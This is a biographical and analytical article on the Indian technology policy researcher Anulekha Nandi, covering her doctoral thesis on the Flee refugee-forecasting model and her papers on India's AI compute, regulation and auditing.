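# Anulekha Nandi: career and work on technology policy

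## Education and work before the Observer Research Foundation

Anulekha Nandi is an Indian researcher on technology policy who writes mainly about the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) and the conditions a country needs to develop it. She came to AI through digital rights work in India and a doctorate at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). She is best known for her time as a Fellow of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a policy research institute in New Delhi. ORF now says on its author page for her that she "was a Fellow" in its Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology, though people still often describe her as a current one. In August 2026, the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), an economic policy institute in Delhi, listed her as a Visiting Fellow.

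Nandi studied at LSE for an MSc in Media, Communication and Development. She also has a cyber law diploma from Mumbai's Government Law College and the Asian School of Cyber Laws. There are no public dates for either. Her PhD, also from LSE, is in Management, in the Information Systems and Innovation programme. Information systems is the study of how organisations build and use computing, and is closer to management and sociology than to computer science. According to ICRIER's page *Dr. Anulekha Nandi*, an LSE studentship paid for the whole doctorate. Her thesis dates from July 2024.

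### Research and editing posts

Nandi's doctoral profile at LSE lists several earlier jobs, most of them with British institutions. It has no dates, so the order below may not be chronological.

Nandi researched technology and human rights for Lord Toby Harris, a Labour member of the UK House of Lords. She was also a research consultant for LSE's Department of Media and Communications, where she worked on children's online safety in projects for a child internet safety body and the government's culture department. Her other work there covered the digitisation of public services and people's access to social protection, such as pensions and subsidised food. She was a research assistant on a project of the Overseas Development Institute, a London think tank, which was funded by Britain's Department for International Development and led by Sonia Livingstone, an LSE professor who studies children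 and digital media. Nandi also worked as an editor for the Global Forum for Media Development, an international network of organisations that support journalism, and led multi-year projects on business and human rights for an employer not named in the profile.

These job titles and subjects show little about what she produced. But she returned to access to welfare and corporate accountability in her work in India, for which publications are available.

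### The Digital Empowerment Foundation

Nandi was manager for research and advocacy at the Digital Empowerment Foundation (DEF), according to her author profile at Global Information Society Watch (GISWatch), a series of reports on the internet and human rights. The foundation is an Indian non-profit that does much of its work on digital access and rights in villages. She led its work on technology policy and digital rights, and helped to evaluate its longer projects on the use of information and communication technologies for social and economic development (ICT4D).

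She was also principal investigator of research by the Digital Empowerment Foundation (DEF) on Facebook's content policy, the rules on what users may post. It isn't clear what this research produced. In 2020 DEF published a study, with a grant from Facebook, of how harmful speech online connects with violence offline. The researchers spent months following social media accounts and the volatile material on them. It is reasonable to guess that this was Nandi's project, but DEF names no individual author.

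Nandi also held two related outside roles, which LSE does not date either. She was a civil society consultant representing India for the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which advised on how governments, companies and others could work together on digital technology. She was also an organisational representative at the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics concerned with free expression and privacy.

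Her dated DEF publications run from 2018 to 2020. The earliest is a report on a summit about misinformation and digital citizenship that DEF held in New Delhi in November 2018. In a 2019 paper she asked how people in rural India could get the welfare they were entitled to, drawing on DEF's programme of village entrepreneurs who provide information services. Another 2019 publication, on AI, has the most bearing on her later career.

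Nandi wrote *Artificial intelligence in education in India* (2019), the India report in *Global Information Society Watch 2019*. This collection from the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of civil society groups, has 40 country reports and several regional and thematic ones. Nandi's report is about a system that the state government of Andhra Pradesh had set up with Microsoft to predict which children would drop out of school. The system began with about 50,000 students in a little over 1,000 schools and grew to cover five million children in 10,000 schools. District officials and head teachers were to receive the predictions so that they could offer counselling or other help.

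The system combined nearly 100 variables from exam results, a national database on school buildings and teachers, and socioeconomic data from Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme. The early results mostly confirmed existing beliefs about dropping out. Girls left more often where schools lacked adequate toilets, and students who did badly in English or mathematics were also more likely to leave.

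Nandi's best argument concerns the children missing from the data. The pilot covered only students in the 10th standard, when they take their first standardised tests. A Microsoft executive had explained this choice by saying that many students leave at that point. Nandi added a more practical reason, that the results for that year were already online, while the records of the lower classes had not been digitised. But free midday meals, a major reason for attending school, stop after the 8th standard, and drop-out rates are highest in the two years that follow. A child who reaches the 10th standard has already coped with losing the meals. Even with more data about these students, a model trained on them may pick up the effect of failed exams and miss the poverty that drove others out earlier.

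Nandi also objected to the system's use of teachers' years of experience, which she considered a poor measure of how well they teach. She argued that beliefs about caste, religion and gender could have entered the model along with the existing research on drop-outs, and that outsiders had no way to check. Microsoft had said that the data stayed in India and that it could not own or reuse them. Nandi replied that this did not settle who had rights over the insights drawn from the data. She also cited an evaluation of Microsoft's cloud services, which found that the company might back up customers' data in the United States by default. India had no data protection law at the time.

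Because the partners had disclosed so little, Nandi relied largely on press coverage, above all a 2016 article in the Indian news outlet The Wire. She had no figures on how often the predictions were right, and no case of a child harmed by the system. Her most serious worry is that profiles of likely drop-outs could one day be used to cut the university places and government jobs reserved for disadvantaged groups, which she presents as conjecture. The report works as a critique of the system's design and the secrecy around it, but its evidence can't establish whether the programme did more harm than good.

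Regulators sometimes offer companies a "sandbox", a trial period for new products under relaxed rules. Nandi's critique led her to propose adding "risk sandboxing", in which developers would test how a product's decisions affect vulnerable groups, using principles of non-discrimination as the standard. She wanted governments to publish their service agreements with AI companies, and developers to disclose their data and modelling choices before any debate about whether the finished algorithm was explainable. She thought that general statements of AI ethics without worked examples let companies avoid the subject of discrimination in practice, and she preferred definite procedures such as impact assessments to promises of "trustworthy AI".

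A year later, *Understanding institutional AI* (Nandi, 2020) covered the subject at greater length, collecting case studies from several sectors in India. DEF presented it as the groundwork for further research on automated decisions and human rights. LSE's repository lists the paper under the Department of Management, with a deposit date of November 2020, so she had probably begun her doctorate there by then.

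### The doctorate

Nandi explained why she returned to university in an undated LSE interview, *Exploring digital innovation processes for humanitarian action*. She said her development work in India required her to adopt digital technology to improve people's lives over the long term, but also to make the public understand that the same technology could deepen inequality, push people to the margins "and even spark violence". She called this a conundrum and wanted to understand the technology well enough to find safeguards against the harm. She also said that after years of deadlines and sudden policy changes, she had some trouble with the change of pace and was trying to "switch off crisis mode" and work more reflectively.

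In the interview she described her research as a study of digital innovation in humanitarian action, which she hoped would help aid organisations improve their services and guard against bad results. ICRIER now describes the same doctorate as work on the management of "complex product innovation and algorithmic systems", without mentioning humanitarian aid. The thesis covers both, using humanitarian innovation as a case from which she builds a theory of complex products. ICRIER's description shifts the emphasis from what aid agencies need to how organisations develop new technology.

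Nandi wrote her thesis, *Bounded Generativity* (2024), under the supervision of Shirin Madon. The thesis is about Flee, an agent-based computer model that a team at Brunel University London builds to forecast where people will go when they flee a conflict. Flee simulates many individuals, each moving according to a set of rules, and adds up their movements to estimate how many will arrive at each camp. An aid agency could use such a forecast to send food, shelter and medicine ahead of time.

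Nandi observed the team from July 2021 to June 2022 without taking part in its work. She sat in on 50 team meetings, many of them outdoors because of COVID-19, and 63 meetings of the research consortia it belonged to. At her first online technical workshop she couldn't follow enough to take notes. A meeting with the charity Save the Children was easier because it covered funding, usability and what field staff could manage, which she knew from her work in India. She then arranged the model's history since 2016 into phases and recorded what the team chose to build in each, who helped and what constraints it faced. For this she adapted the Choice Framework, a method from her old field, ICT4D. Dorothea Kleine had devised it from the economist Amartya Sen's ideas on human development.

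The theory concerns "generativity", the capacity of a digital technology to lead to uses and additions that its makers did not plan. The usual example is a smartphone's operating system. It is modular, with standard connections between separate parts, so thousands of outside developers can add apps without knowing how the rest works or consulting one another. Scholars of digital innovation had tended to treat this capacity as unbounded. Nandi objects that they had drawn their theory from mature products with mass markets, and that new technologies usually have neither.

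Some of Flee's tools are generic and reusable, but its core code and the rules about how people move depend closely on one another, so nobody can simply plug in an addition. To include food shortages, the spread of fighting or the weather, the team had to bring together the right specialists, data, money and computing power for each problem, and it often managed only part of what it wanted. An early attempt to work out the best sites for camps lapsed because no partner was interested, and the team resumed it years later, when two research projects could support it. American sanctions also constrained the work. Iranian researchers on the team could not use a supercomputer in Stuttgart because it was made in the United States.

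Nandi calls this "bounded generativity". The technology can still grow in unforeseen directions, but its own structure, the people and organisations around it, and wider conditions such as law, war and funding limit which directions are open at any moment. She describes the process as deliberative, because the team chooses each step, and evolutionary, because each step leaves behind tools and unsolved problems that shape the next. Fürstenau and colleagues had already used the phrase in 2023 in a narrower sense, to describe how the group of participants around a digital platform settles as the platform gains users.

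Nandi studied only one case. She offers her idea as a proposition for others to test and says that it has no predictive value. She also could not judge whether Flee forecasts well in a live crisis, because no agency had used it in the field by the end of her fieldwork. She can show in detail how the model took its present form. That seems enough to support her point about smartphone-style theories, which a single clear exception can weaken, but it is not enough to support a general theory of new technology.

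Near the end of the thesis, Nandi returns to the concern for safeguards she had voiced in the interview, as she discusses forecasting tools other than Flee. One example is a pilot scheme in the Philippines that would release aid before a typhoon struck if the forecast damage passed certain thresholds. In December 2021 Typhoon Rai grew much stronger in the last hours before landfall. The forecasting model missed the change, possibly because the storm hit regions outside the pilot area, and the organisers had already called off the plan because the storm had met none of the thresholds. The typhoon damaged or destroyed 2.1 million houses. Nandi sees setting such a threshold as a choice about values as well as a technical one, because it determines who gets help and is usually made by experts far from the disaster.

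She also extended the argument to ChatGPT. Outsiders can build many things on top of it, she wrote, but the product itself tightly combines data, computing and expertise, so the theory of modular products fits it badly too. She suggested that deepfakes and racial bias in facial recognition could be a "dark side" of bounded generativity. These remarks are brief, and she had done no fieldwork on any of those systems. She left it to later research to find out whether they develop as Flee did.

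## Joining the Observer Research Foundation and the policy papers of 2024

Nandi's next employer, the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), was much closer to big business and the state than DEF had been. *Parent Entity* (2020), an article in The Caravan, an Indian magazine that has investigated ORF, reports that Dhirubhai Ambani, the founder of Reliance Industries, oversaw the think tank's beginnings in the early 1990s. Reliance, which the magazine calls India's richest corporation, has been by far ORF's largest donor.

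ORF's published donor lists confirm this. In the year to March 2025, when Nandi's first papers for ORF appeared, Reliance gave INR 225 million (about US$2.7 million) of the roughly INR 370 million listed in ORF's *Domestic contributions received*. It was the only Indian donor to give core funding, while the others paid for particular projects. The Indian arm of Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, came second with INR 85 million. India's Ministry of External Affairs gave about INR 15.5 million. ORF's *Foreign contributions received* lists about INR 185 million more, the largest share from the Gates Foundation and smaller sums from the US State Department, Microsoft and Google.

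The ministry's money is a small part of the total, and ORF's closeness to the government shows more in the Raisina Dialogue, a foreign policy conference the two have run together every year since 2016. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says over 3,000 people from 120 countries attended in 2026. The Caravan reported in 2020 that ORF bore much of the cost and did much of the organising, while the ministry lent its official standing and some funds. S. Jaishankar became foreign minister in May 2019, and his son Dhruva joined ORF that September to direct its work in the United States. However, the government does not appear to fund ORF as an institution. In a 2024 parliamentary answer, the Ministry of External Affairs' *Strategies for Strengthening India's Foreign Policy*, a minister confirmed official support for the Raisina Dialogue but named two other think tanks as recipients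 of annual funding.

ORF says it is independent, and there is no evidence that a donor or an official influenced what Nandi wrote. But her first paper there recommended public support for Indian AI companies, which could benefit Reliance. The paper mentions a 2023 agreement between the American chipmaker Nvidia and Jio Platforms to build a model for Indian languages, but not that Jio belongs to Reliance.

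ORF gives no date for Nandi's arrival. Her earliest known paper for it came out in May 2024, two months before the date on her thesis, so she probably joined while finishing her doctorate. Her title that June was Fellow in "Technology, Economy, and Society". In January 2025 she was a Fellow in both the Centre for Digital Societies and the security centre named on ORF's author page for her. She wrote short commentaries as well as the longer papers. Titles on the security centre's page, the Observer Research Foundation's *Issue Briefs*, include pieces on deepfakes and identity checks, gaps in data, and AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

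### Digital Dreams, Real Challenges

In *Digital Dreams, Real Challenges*, Nandi and Siddharth Yadav (2024) surveyed what India had and lacked for developing AI. Yadav studies the social and philosophical implications of new technologies. The paper treats AI as an ecosystem of companies, public bodies, resources and rules that depend on one another. Computing power and data are at the base. Companies use these to build platforms and software tools, which others use to develop models. The applications that people use are at the top. A shortage at one level limits what anyone can do at the next.

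The paper's clearest example is an Indian startup. It often has to collect its own data, which is slow and expensive, and venture capital firms rarely fund years of collecting before there is a product to sell. The startup therefore needs income from the beginning and cannot build a foundation model, the large general-purpose kind that developers adapt to many tasks. Instead, it depends on someone else's model, usually American, which may fit Indian conditions badly. Large technology companies already hold the data, so they can train more accurate models at lower cost.

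India had enough data, but public bodies kept their records in different formats, with few of the labels that developers need, and combining them took a lot of work. Language was a further problem because no Indian language was among the ten most common on the internet, and companies training models on web text had little commercial reason to cover the smaller ones. Nandi and Yadav therefore argue for public funding. They cite Bhashini, a translation platform from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), and AI4Bharat, a group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras that releases open models and datasets for 22 languages.

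Developers in India accounted for 24% of AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, ahead of the EU and UK together (17%) and the United States (14%). But Indian projects received the fewest "stars", GitHub's version of likes, among the countries compared. Employers were short of an estimated 213,000 AI professionals, and many engineering graduates left to take doctorates abroad. The law also caused difficulties, because India had no statute specifically on AI and its patent law excludes computer programs "per se", a phrase that patent officers and courts read in different ways. Some Indian companies instead obtained their patents through a firm in the United States, where the process could take as little as two months.

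#### Compute and money

In March 2024 the Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a programme to fund computing power, datasets, models and safety tools. Nandi and Yadav put its outlay at INR 100 billion, or US$1.2 billion. The government planned to expand the supercomputers of the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, a public body, and to give startups and researchers access to AI chips through partnerships with private companies.

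To show how far India had to go, the paper compares Indian supercomputers with foreign ones. It gives speeds of 5.26 petaflops for Param Siddhi and about 13 for AIRAWAT, against 23.5 for Frontera at the University of Texas and 61.4 for China's Tianhe-2A. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.) It also ranks Param Siddhi 63rd in the world and AIRAWAT 75th, although AIRAWAT is more than twice as fast. These ranks are not directly comparable because they come from different editions of the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the fastest supercomputers. Param Siddhi was 63rd in late 2020, and AIRAWAT was 75th in mid-2023.

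The second and more important fault is that the two foreign machines were far from the fastest of the time. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had passed 1,000 petaflops in 2022 and still led the list when the paper came out. The paper's figures suggest that the best foreign machine was about five times as fast as AIRAWAT, when the real factor was around ninety. Correcting this strengthens its case for more computing power, but a reader who relied on the paper would have badly underestimated the task.

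Private investment shows a similar gap. Indian AI startups raised US$3.24 billion in 2022, their best year until then. That was over 40% of everything Indian AI companies had raised in the decade from 2013. American companies raised US$47.36 billion in the same year and Chinese companies US$13.41 billion. Private investors therefore put almost forty times as much into American AI in one year as India planned to spend on its entire mission. The paper also compares the Indian outlay with the US$1.7 billion that American government departments allocated to non-defence AI research. This comparison understates the gap, because the Indian sum was to cover five years.

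#### Collaborative self-reliance

Nandi and Yadav propose to address these shortages through "collaborative self-reliance", which means using foreign products and partnerships for what India lacks while building Indian replacements. They present it as a middle way between the Chinese and American models. In China, the government chose companies such as Alibaba and Tencent to lead in particular fields and share their tools with smaller firms. In the United States, technology companies and venture capital led. Nandi and Yadav think the Chinese model can restrict innovation and the American model can produce overvalued companies and layoffs.

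They make six recommendations. The government should adopt common standards for its data, so that developers can combine datasets. It should publish a roadmap, with dates and milestones, for moving from foreign to Indian technology. Public money should go to basic capabilities that venture capital will not fund, such as foundation models and hardware. The other three are support for open-source developers, better research conditions so that talented people stay, and standards for managing the trust, risk and security of AI systems.

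The roadmap seems the most important of the six measures, because without one it is hard to tell collaboration from ordinary dependence. The paper cites Bhashini, for example, as a sign that India intends to move to its own technology, but also reports that it ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A roadmap would have to specify whether that arrangement was temporary and, if so, when it should end. The paper proposes no dates, and it does not rank the measures or estimate their cost, though a government with US$1.2 billion could not do everything at once. It acknowledges that covering the whole ecosystem left no room to examine its parts more closely.

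The paper is also much less critical of the government than Nandi's 2019 report on the school drop-out system. MeitY had told large technology companies to seek permission before launching "under-tested" AI platforms in India, and later withdrew the requirement. Nandi and Yadav record the reversal without asking what went wrong. Elsewhere they take official plans as a sign that the government means to fix the gaps they describe. Nandi's new employer, her co-author or the paper's aim of advising ministries may have contributed to the milder tone.

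### Moving Horizons

*'Moving Horizons'* (Saran, Nandi and Patil, 2024) turned from the building of AI to its regulation. The report, published that June, grew out of a keynote speech that Samir Saran, ORF's president, had given at Stanford University in April. The third author, Sameer Patil, was a senior fellow in security and technology. The ideas therefore cannot be credited to Nandi alone, and the main argument may well be Saran's. The footnotes offer some hints about who contributed what. A passage on the Council of Europe's AI treaty cites a commentary Nandi had published on 22 May, and several concepts come from information systems and innovation management, her doctoral fields. A comparison with vaccine trials comes from an earlier article by Saran and two other writers.

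Saran and colleagues begin with three conditions that they think any regulator has to deal with.

- **Data.** Using data does not use it up, so it differs from a shared pasture that too many animals can ruin. The authors still see a "tragedy" of the commons. Companies collect what people post and turn it into products, over which those people have no rights and from which they receive no payment.
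- **Market power.** A few companies hold both the data and the computing power, and newcomers have to rent from them. Testing a system for bias costs money and time, and with few rules in force a company gains by skipping it.
- **Geography.** The United States and China develop AI and the European Union regulates it. Poorer countries provide data, and then find themselves under rules made elsewhere.

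Two case studies, one on military AI and the other on voice assistants and sex robots, then illustrate harms that markets produce. They are the weakest part of the report. The report puts the value of the sex robot industry at US$200 million in 2022, with 56,000 robots sold a year at US$5,000 to US$15,000 each. Even at the lowest price, those sales would total US$280 million. The report then proposes a framework that uses neither case study.

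Their discussion of liability is more important to the paper's argument. When a system that learns from its users causes harm, its maker may not have foreseen the behaviour, and the usual legal idea of a defective product fits poorly. Treating the AI as an agent of whoever deploys it would make the deployer liable, which would discourage companies from using AI at all. Making the AI a legal person would raise the question of whether it can own property or sign contracts. Saran and colleagues choose none of these approaches, but warn that companies can avoid responsibility by default until the matter is settled.

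#### Ethics, law and risk classes

The paper criticizes international AI governance for consisting mostly of ethical principles, which bind nobody and let governments avoid changing the law. Principles can also conflict in practice. A developer who wants a dataset to represent everyone may have to collect more personal information, which reduces privacy, and a list of principles doesn't settle whether representation or privacy should take priority. In her 2019 report, Nandi had already objected to general statements of ethics.

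Their main example, the Council of Europe's treaty of May 2024, only partly fits because it was the first binding treaty on AI, not a case of voluntary ethics. They object that it specifies little about who must do what beyond following general principles, and does not explicitly address liability. That is a fair criticism of vague law, but it also shows that making a text binding is not enough.

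They then turn to risk-based regulation, in which rules get stricter as harm becomes more likely or more serious. The best-known example, the EU's AI Act, bans some uses of AI, places heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, requires openness about others and leaves the rest largely alone. Saran and colleagues raise three objections to relying on risk classes. Countries and industries differ in how much risk they accept. Some risk remains even after a company has put strong controls in place. And a class assigned in advance may miss the many harms that come from conditions no single product creates, such as unrepresentative data that developers everywhere reuse, or that emerge only as a system learns from its users.

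The last objection is the strongest, though the AI Act is less rigid than it implies. Providers of high-risk systems have to monitor them after sale, and the European Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list. The paper doesn't discuss either provision.

#### How the framework works

The report proposes keeping risk assessment but combining it with responsive regulation, an approach associated with the Australian scholar John Braithwaite. A responsive regulator starts with help and persuasion and turns to penalties if they fail. Braithwaite pictures this as pyramids, with the mild measures that regulators use most often at the base and the severe ones at the top. In the combined approach, the regulator uses the risk assessment to judge how serious a problem is and the company's response to decide how hard to push.

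There are four steps. First, officials define the problem, work out whom it affects and find the right department. They need the skills to do this again as the technology changes. Second, they map the risks, with their causes and severity, and use the map to divide responsibility among those involved. Third, governments, businesses, users and academics agree on standards and guidance that companies can use to show they have reduced the harm, and revise them as they learn more. The fourth step is "networked escalation", in which the company regulates itself at first. If that fails, an industry or professional body steps in, then a government regulator, and the last resort is to shut the system down. Companies are expected to cooperate earlier if they believe the regulator can escalate.

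The conclusion adds two proposals. New systems would go through stages like those for COVID-19 vaccines, with a controlled trial first, then testing on a large population, and only then commercial use. Auditors would regularly examine algorithms, as they do company accounts.

#### A biased hiring tool

Saran and colleagues mention hiring algorithms that discriminate by gender, race, religion or disability, but they do not apply the four steps to one. For example, a program that an Indian employer buys to rank job applicants might place women below equally qualified men.

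In the first step, officials would have to decide whether the case belongs to the labour ministry, MeitY or both. Mapping the causes in the second step might show that the vendor trained the program on past hiring decisions that favoured men. It could also reveal a bias in the underlying foreign foundation model, or a setting the employer had chosen. The vendor, the model's developer and the employer might then share responsibility. The framework is most useful here because a regulator that looked only at the finished program could easily miss the model beneath it.

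In the third step, the parties would agree on a test, such as comparing how often the program shortlists men and women with similar qualifications, and the vendor would receive guidance on passing it. The vendor would then try to correct the program. If that failed, the case would go to an industry body and then a regulator, and could end with the program being withdrawn.

The report gives the order of the stages but does not define what it means by "fails", so there is no threshold for moving from one stage to the next. It does not specify how large a gap between men and women is too large, how many months the vendor has, or whether a second offence should skip a stage. Escalation is supposed to depend on how serious the risk is, so a dangerous system might start at a higher stage, but the report gives no scale for that either. Meanwhile the program goes on rejecting women, who have no procedure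 for making a complaint or obtaining compensation. Support is limited to guidance and standards, with no reward for a vendor that does better than the minimum.

The lack of exact thresholds can be defended because the report is a template for many countries, and thresholds depend on each country's laws. Responsive regulation also deliberately leaves a lot to the regulator's judgement, because a company that knows the exact limit can stay just inside it. But the report names only types of body to exercise that judgement. An industry association would decide at the second stage, and its members might include the vendor. For the third stage, India had no AI regulator in 2024, nor any law on AI that clearly allowed a ministry to withdraw a private hiring program. In her later work, Nandi addressed who should oversee AI.

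## Work on computing power and AI oversight from 2025, and the move to ICRIER

*India's AI Imperative* (Nandi, Chandola and Sarma, 2025) collects 15 essays, mostly by ORF researchers, on India's position in AI and what the country still lacked. Basu Chandola and Anirban Sarma worked with Nandi at ORF's Centre for Digital Societies, which Sarma directed. Nandi wrote the chapter on compute, meaning the chips, supercomputers and cloud services needed to train and run AI, and co-wrote a chapter on institutions with two others. These chapters address how India should pay for computing power and who should enforce its rules on AI, two questions her 2024 papers had left open.

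In their introduction, the editors note how widely estimates of India's readiness differed. An International Monetary Fund index ranked it 72nd of 174 countries, while a Boston Consulting Group index put it in the top ten of 73. Most indexes rated its workforce as strong and its infrastructure as weaker. The editors also make a serious mistake, writing that AI is expected to help India become a US$26 trillion economy by 2027. India's economy was worth about US$4 trillion when they wrote, and the article they cite is about 2047, the hundredth year of Indian independence.

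### Public or private compute

Nandi's chapter starts from the market power of the few companies that supply computing power, a subject *Moving Horizons* had also discussed. Chips had also become a foreign policy issue, as the United States kept tightening its controls on exports to China and more countries wanted their own capacity.

The IndiaAI Mission aimed to provide 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in AI, with a subsidy of up to 50%. Meta alone planned to have 600,000 by 2025, sixty times as many. The comparison is rough because GPUs differ a lot in power, but the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that Meta was ahead.

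How much this mattered depended on what Indians wanted the chips for. Most demand came from companies building applications, which mainly need compute to run finished models, known as inference. Training a large language model is far more expensive: Nandi put it at between US$500,000 and US$4.6 million, compared with a fraction of a cent to process 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) during inference. Her figures came from a 2023 estimate by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and were much too low for the leading models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that year that GPT-4 had cost more than US$100 million to train.

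She also garbled her explanation of the difference, writing that training takes three times as long as inference because the training data are about 3 million times larger than a prompt. The factor of three applies to each token, so by her numbers training takes about nine million times as much computation as reading one prompt. Both corrections support her view that India would struggle to train its own large models, and they make the target of 10,000 GPUs look even smaller.

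Nearly 45% of the mission's budget was for compute. Some experts advised the government against spending this money on machines because India was so far behind, and thought private companies were better suited to distributing computing power and bearing the risks. The government could instead buy capacity from the largest cloud companies and pass it on. Nandi acknowledged that public ownership had two further problems, since GPUs need constant upgrading and the AIRAWAT supercomputer had recently suffered a maintenance failure and lost data.

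She still argued for public investment, because it leaves the country with assets and the institutions that build and run the machines learn from doing so. It also gives academic researchers access to computing power they could not otherwise afford. Her example was AI4Bharat, a group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, which was developing a language model with the startup Sarvam AI on the supercomputers of the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC). Charities and companies supported the work with grants. Nandi thought such projects would depend too heavily on outside money if there were no public machines.

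The example supports her argument about access, though a subsidy for rented GPUs might have helped the same researchers just as much. She gives no example of institutional learning, and AIRAWAT's troubles are evidence against it. Public bodies may learn to run such machines partly by running them badly at first, but to show that, she would have needed evidence that C-DAC had improved over the years.

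Her strategy has three parts, and public investment is only one of them. She also supported a government marketplace, in which approved data centres, cloud companies and startups would bid to offer computing power at the lowest rates. The remaining part was policy support for Indian innovation, for which she had two candidates:

- **Open Cloud Compute**, a project with 24 participating organisations, planned a network of 10,000 very small data centres across the country, close to their users. It was still at the proof-of-concept stage, and power supplies and internet speeds outside the biggest cities were inadequate.
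- **RISC-V**, an open design standard for processors, lets startups develop chips without licensing a proprietary design. C-DAC and IIT Madras both had projects of this kind, but Nandi was unsure that the chips could be scaled up for advanced AI.

She also suggested smaller steps, such as India seeking time on American supercomputers under an existing technology agreement and awarding time on its own through competitive research grants. A forum of users, modelled on a European proposal, could tell the funding bodies what researchers needed. She warned against concentrating only on the most powerful machines, because small and specialised models need less compute and can be just as useful in their own fields.

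#### How many GPUs India has

The government passed its target almost at once, announcing more than 18,000 GPUs by the end of January 2025. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* puts the number approved by mid-2025 at 34,333, though suppliers had installed only about half. In March 2026 a minister told parliament that the mission had "onboarded" 38,231, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Startups and academics could use each GPU for about 65 rupees an hour, well under a US dollar.

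The current number of GPUs is less certain. Republic World's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs in a Week* (2026) reported that the IT minister had promised this increase in February, five weeks before parliament heard the figure of 38,231. An undated trade article, *MeitY adds 24,000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, says the total has "reportedly" reached 62,000 and gives an eventual goal of 200,000. The government's Digital India website, last updated on 5 November 2026, still gives more than 38,000, which is the safer figure and nearly four times the original target.

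Most of this growth seems to have come through the marketplace, where private cloud companies approved by the government supply the GPUs and the state subsidises the users. Nandi had supported this arrangement, as had the experts who did not want the government to own machines, and they appear to have been right about speed. The evidence on access is thinner. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, IANS counts 27 from academics and researchers, 78 from government bodies and 76 from startups and small businesses. These counts do not show how much computing time each group received, or whether public institutions would have learned more by running the machines themselves.

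The Indian government has since taken a position close to Nandi's on the size of models. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, in the government's Economic Survey, rejects the pursuit of scale for its own sake, given the country's limited capital, energy and computing power, and prefers separate approaches for different sectors.

### A central regulator

Compute can also be used to regulate AI. Nandi's chapter mentions that the EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a "systemic risk". A country with such a rule needs someone to check the figures and act on them. In the chapter on institutions, Nandi, Chandola and Debajyoti Chakravarty, a research assistant at ORF, recommended that India create a body to oversee AI.

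The chapter describes many public bodies working on AI. Since 2018 the ministries of commerce, defence and electronics had each had a task force or committees on AI. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, had written a national strategy and two papers on responsible AI, and the regulators of banking, securities, telecommunications and competition had started their own work. A proposed Digital India Act, with provisions for high-risk AI, had made little progress. The chapter describes the official approach as alternating between "hands-off" and interventionist.

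Nandi and colleagues argue that this patchwork suits AI badly because the same technology is used in every sector. Indian policy papers had proposed new bodies for parts of the system, such as data, but none of these would be responsible for the whole. A central body could coordinate the others, assess and enforce companies' compliance with the rules, and decide disputes. The model was Spain's AI supervisory agency, one of the first set up by any country. Its work also includes training, public awareness and regulatory sandboxes.

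This would fill part of the gap in *Moving Horizons*, the 2024 paper that included a government regulator in its escalation scheme but did not name it. The chapter recommends the same responsive, risk-based approach. A body with the power to decide disputes might also hear complaints, for example from women whom a hiring program had rejected.

But the proposal is only a paragraph long and does not address a difficulty raised by the Spanish comparison. Spain created its agency to enforce the EU's AI Act. India had no AI law, so its regulator would have needed either a new statute or powers taken from existing ones. The chapter also reports that India did not want to regulate AI heavily, so its ministers would have had to be persuaded. Nandi and colleagues also do not explain how the body would share work with the banking and securities regulators, which know their industries better than a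 new agency could. A bank with a biased lending model might have to answer to both the new agency and the banking regulator.

### Existing laws and AI auditors

Nandi returned to oversight that September in *AI Governance in India* (Nandi, 2025), a brief for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research institute. The brief discussed a government report from earlier in the year that proposed guidelines for AI. The report favoured applying existing laws to AI over passing a single new one. It also proposed technical tools to detect problems and check compliance on a scale officials could not manage by hand. A committee from several ministries would coordinate the work, with a technical secretariat and a database of AI incidents.

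The IndiaAI Mission was already funding tools of this kind. Some test whether a model treats different groups unfairly or help explain its decisions. Others carry out "machine unlearning", which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. Nandi compared the approach to India's public digital infrastructure, in which the software itself handles consent and identity checks across many services.

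She broadly supported the plan but thought it overlooked the people who would have to carry it out. She argued that someone has to work out how older laws apply to AI, and that technical tools need skilled users and agreed methods before their results can be trusted. Her most distinctive proposal in the brief was therefore that India should develop AI auditing as a profession, with standards for audits and risk management, and rules on auditors' legal liability. *Moving Horizons* had already called for regular audits of algorithms, but did not cover who would be qualified to do them or what would happen when auditors made mistakes.

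In 2023 the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a technical body in India's telecommunications department, published a standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. Nandi suggested making it part of routine audits, together with international standards such as ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checking the hiring program could use a method like this instead of relying on a test the vendor had designed.

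Liability matters because the company under audit often pays the auditor, who may want to keep it as a client. The risk of being sued or penalised for a careless report gives the auditor a reason to be strict. It could also make audits expensive, or lead auditors to certify only what they can measure easily. The brief doesn't discuss these effects, or specify which systems would need an audit, who would license the auditors and whether companies would have to show them training data. Without a right to see the data, an auditor might know little more than the outsiders who could not check the school drop-out system in Andhra Pradesh.

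Nandi wanted compliance duties to vary with a company's size and capacity, so that startups could meet them, and she did not want AI governance to take much public money from India's other social and economic needs. But she also wanted investment in national and state institutions to oversee compliance, and the brief does not estimate what these would cost.

#### Do the two texts agree?

The January chapter and the September brief both call for better coordination in India and favour rules suited to Indian conditions. The chapter proposes one central body with the power to enforce rules on companies and decide cases, while in the brief Nandi suggests setting up the interministerial committee and does not mention a central regulator. A committee can help ministries to agree, but each ministry or sectoral regulator would still enforce its own laws, and a harm outside all of their remits might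 go unaddressed.

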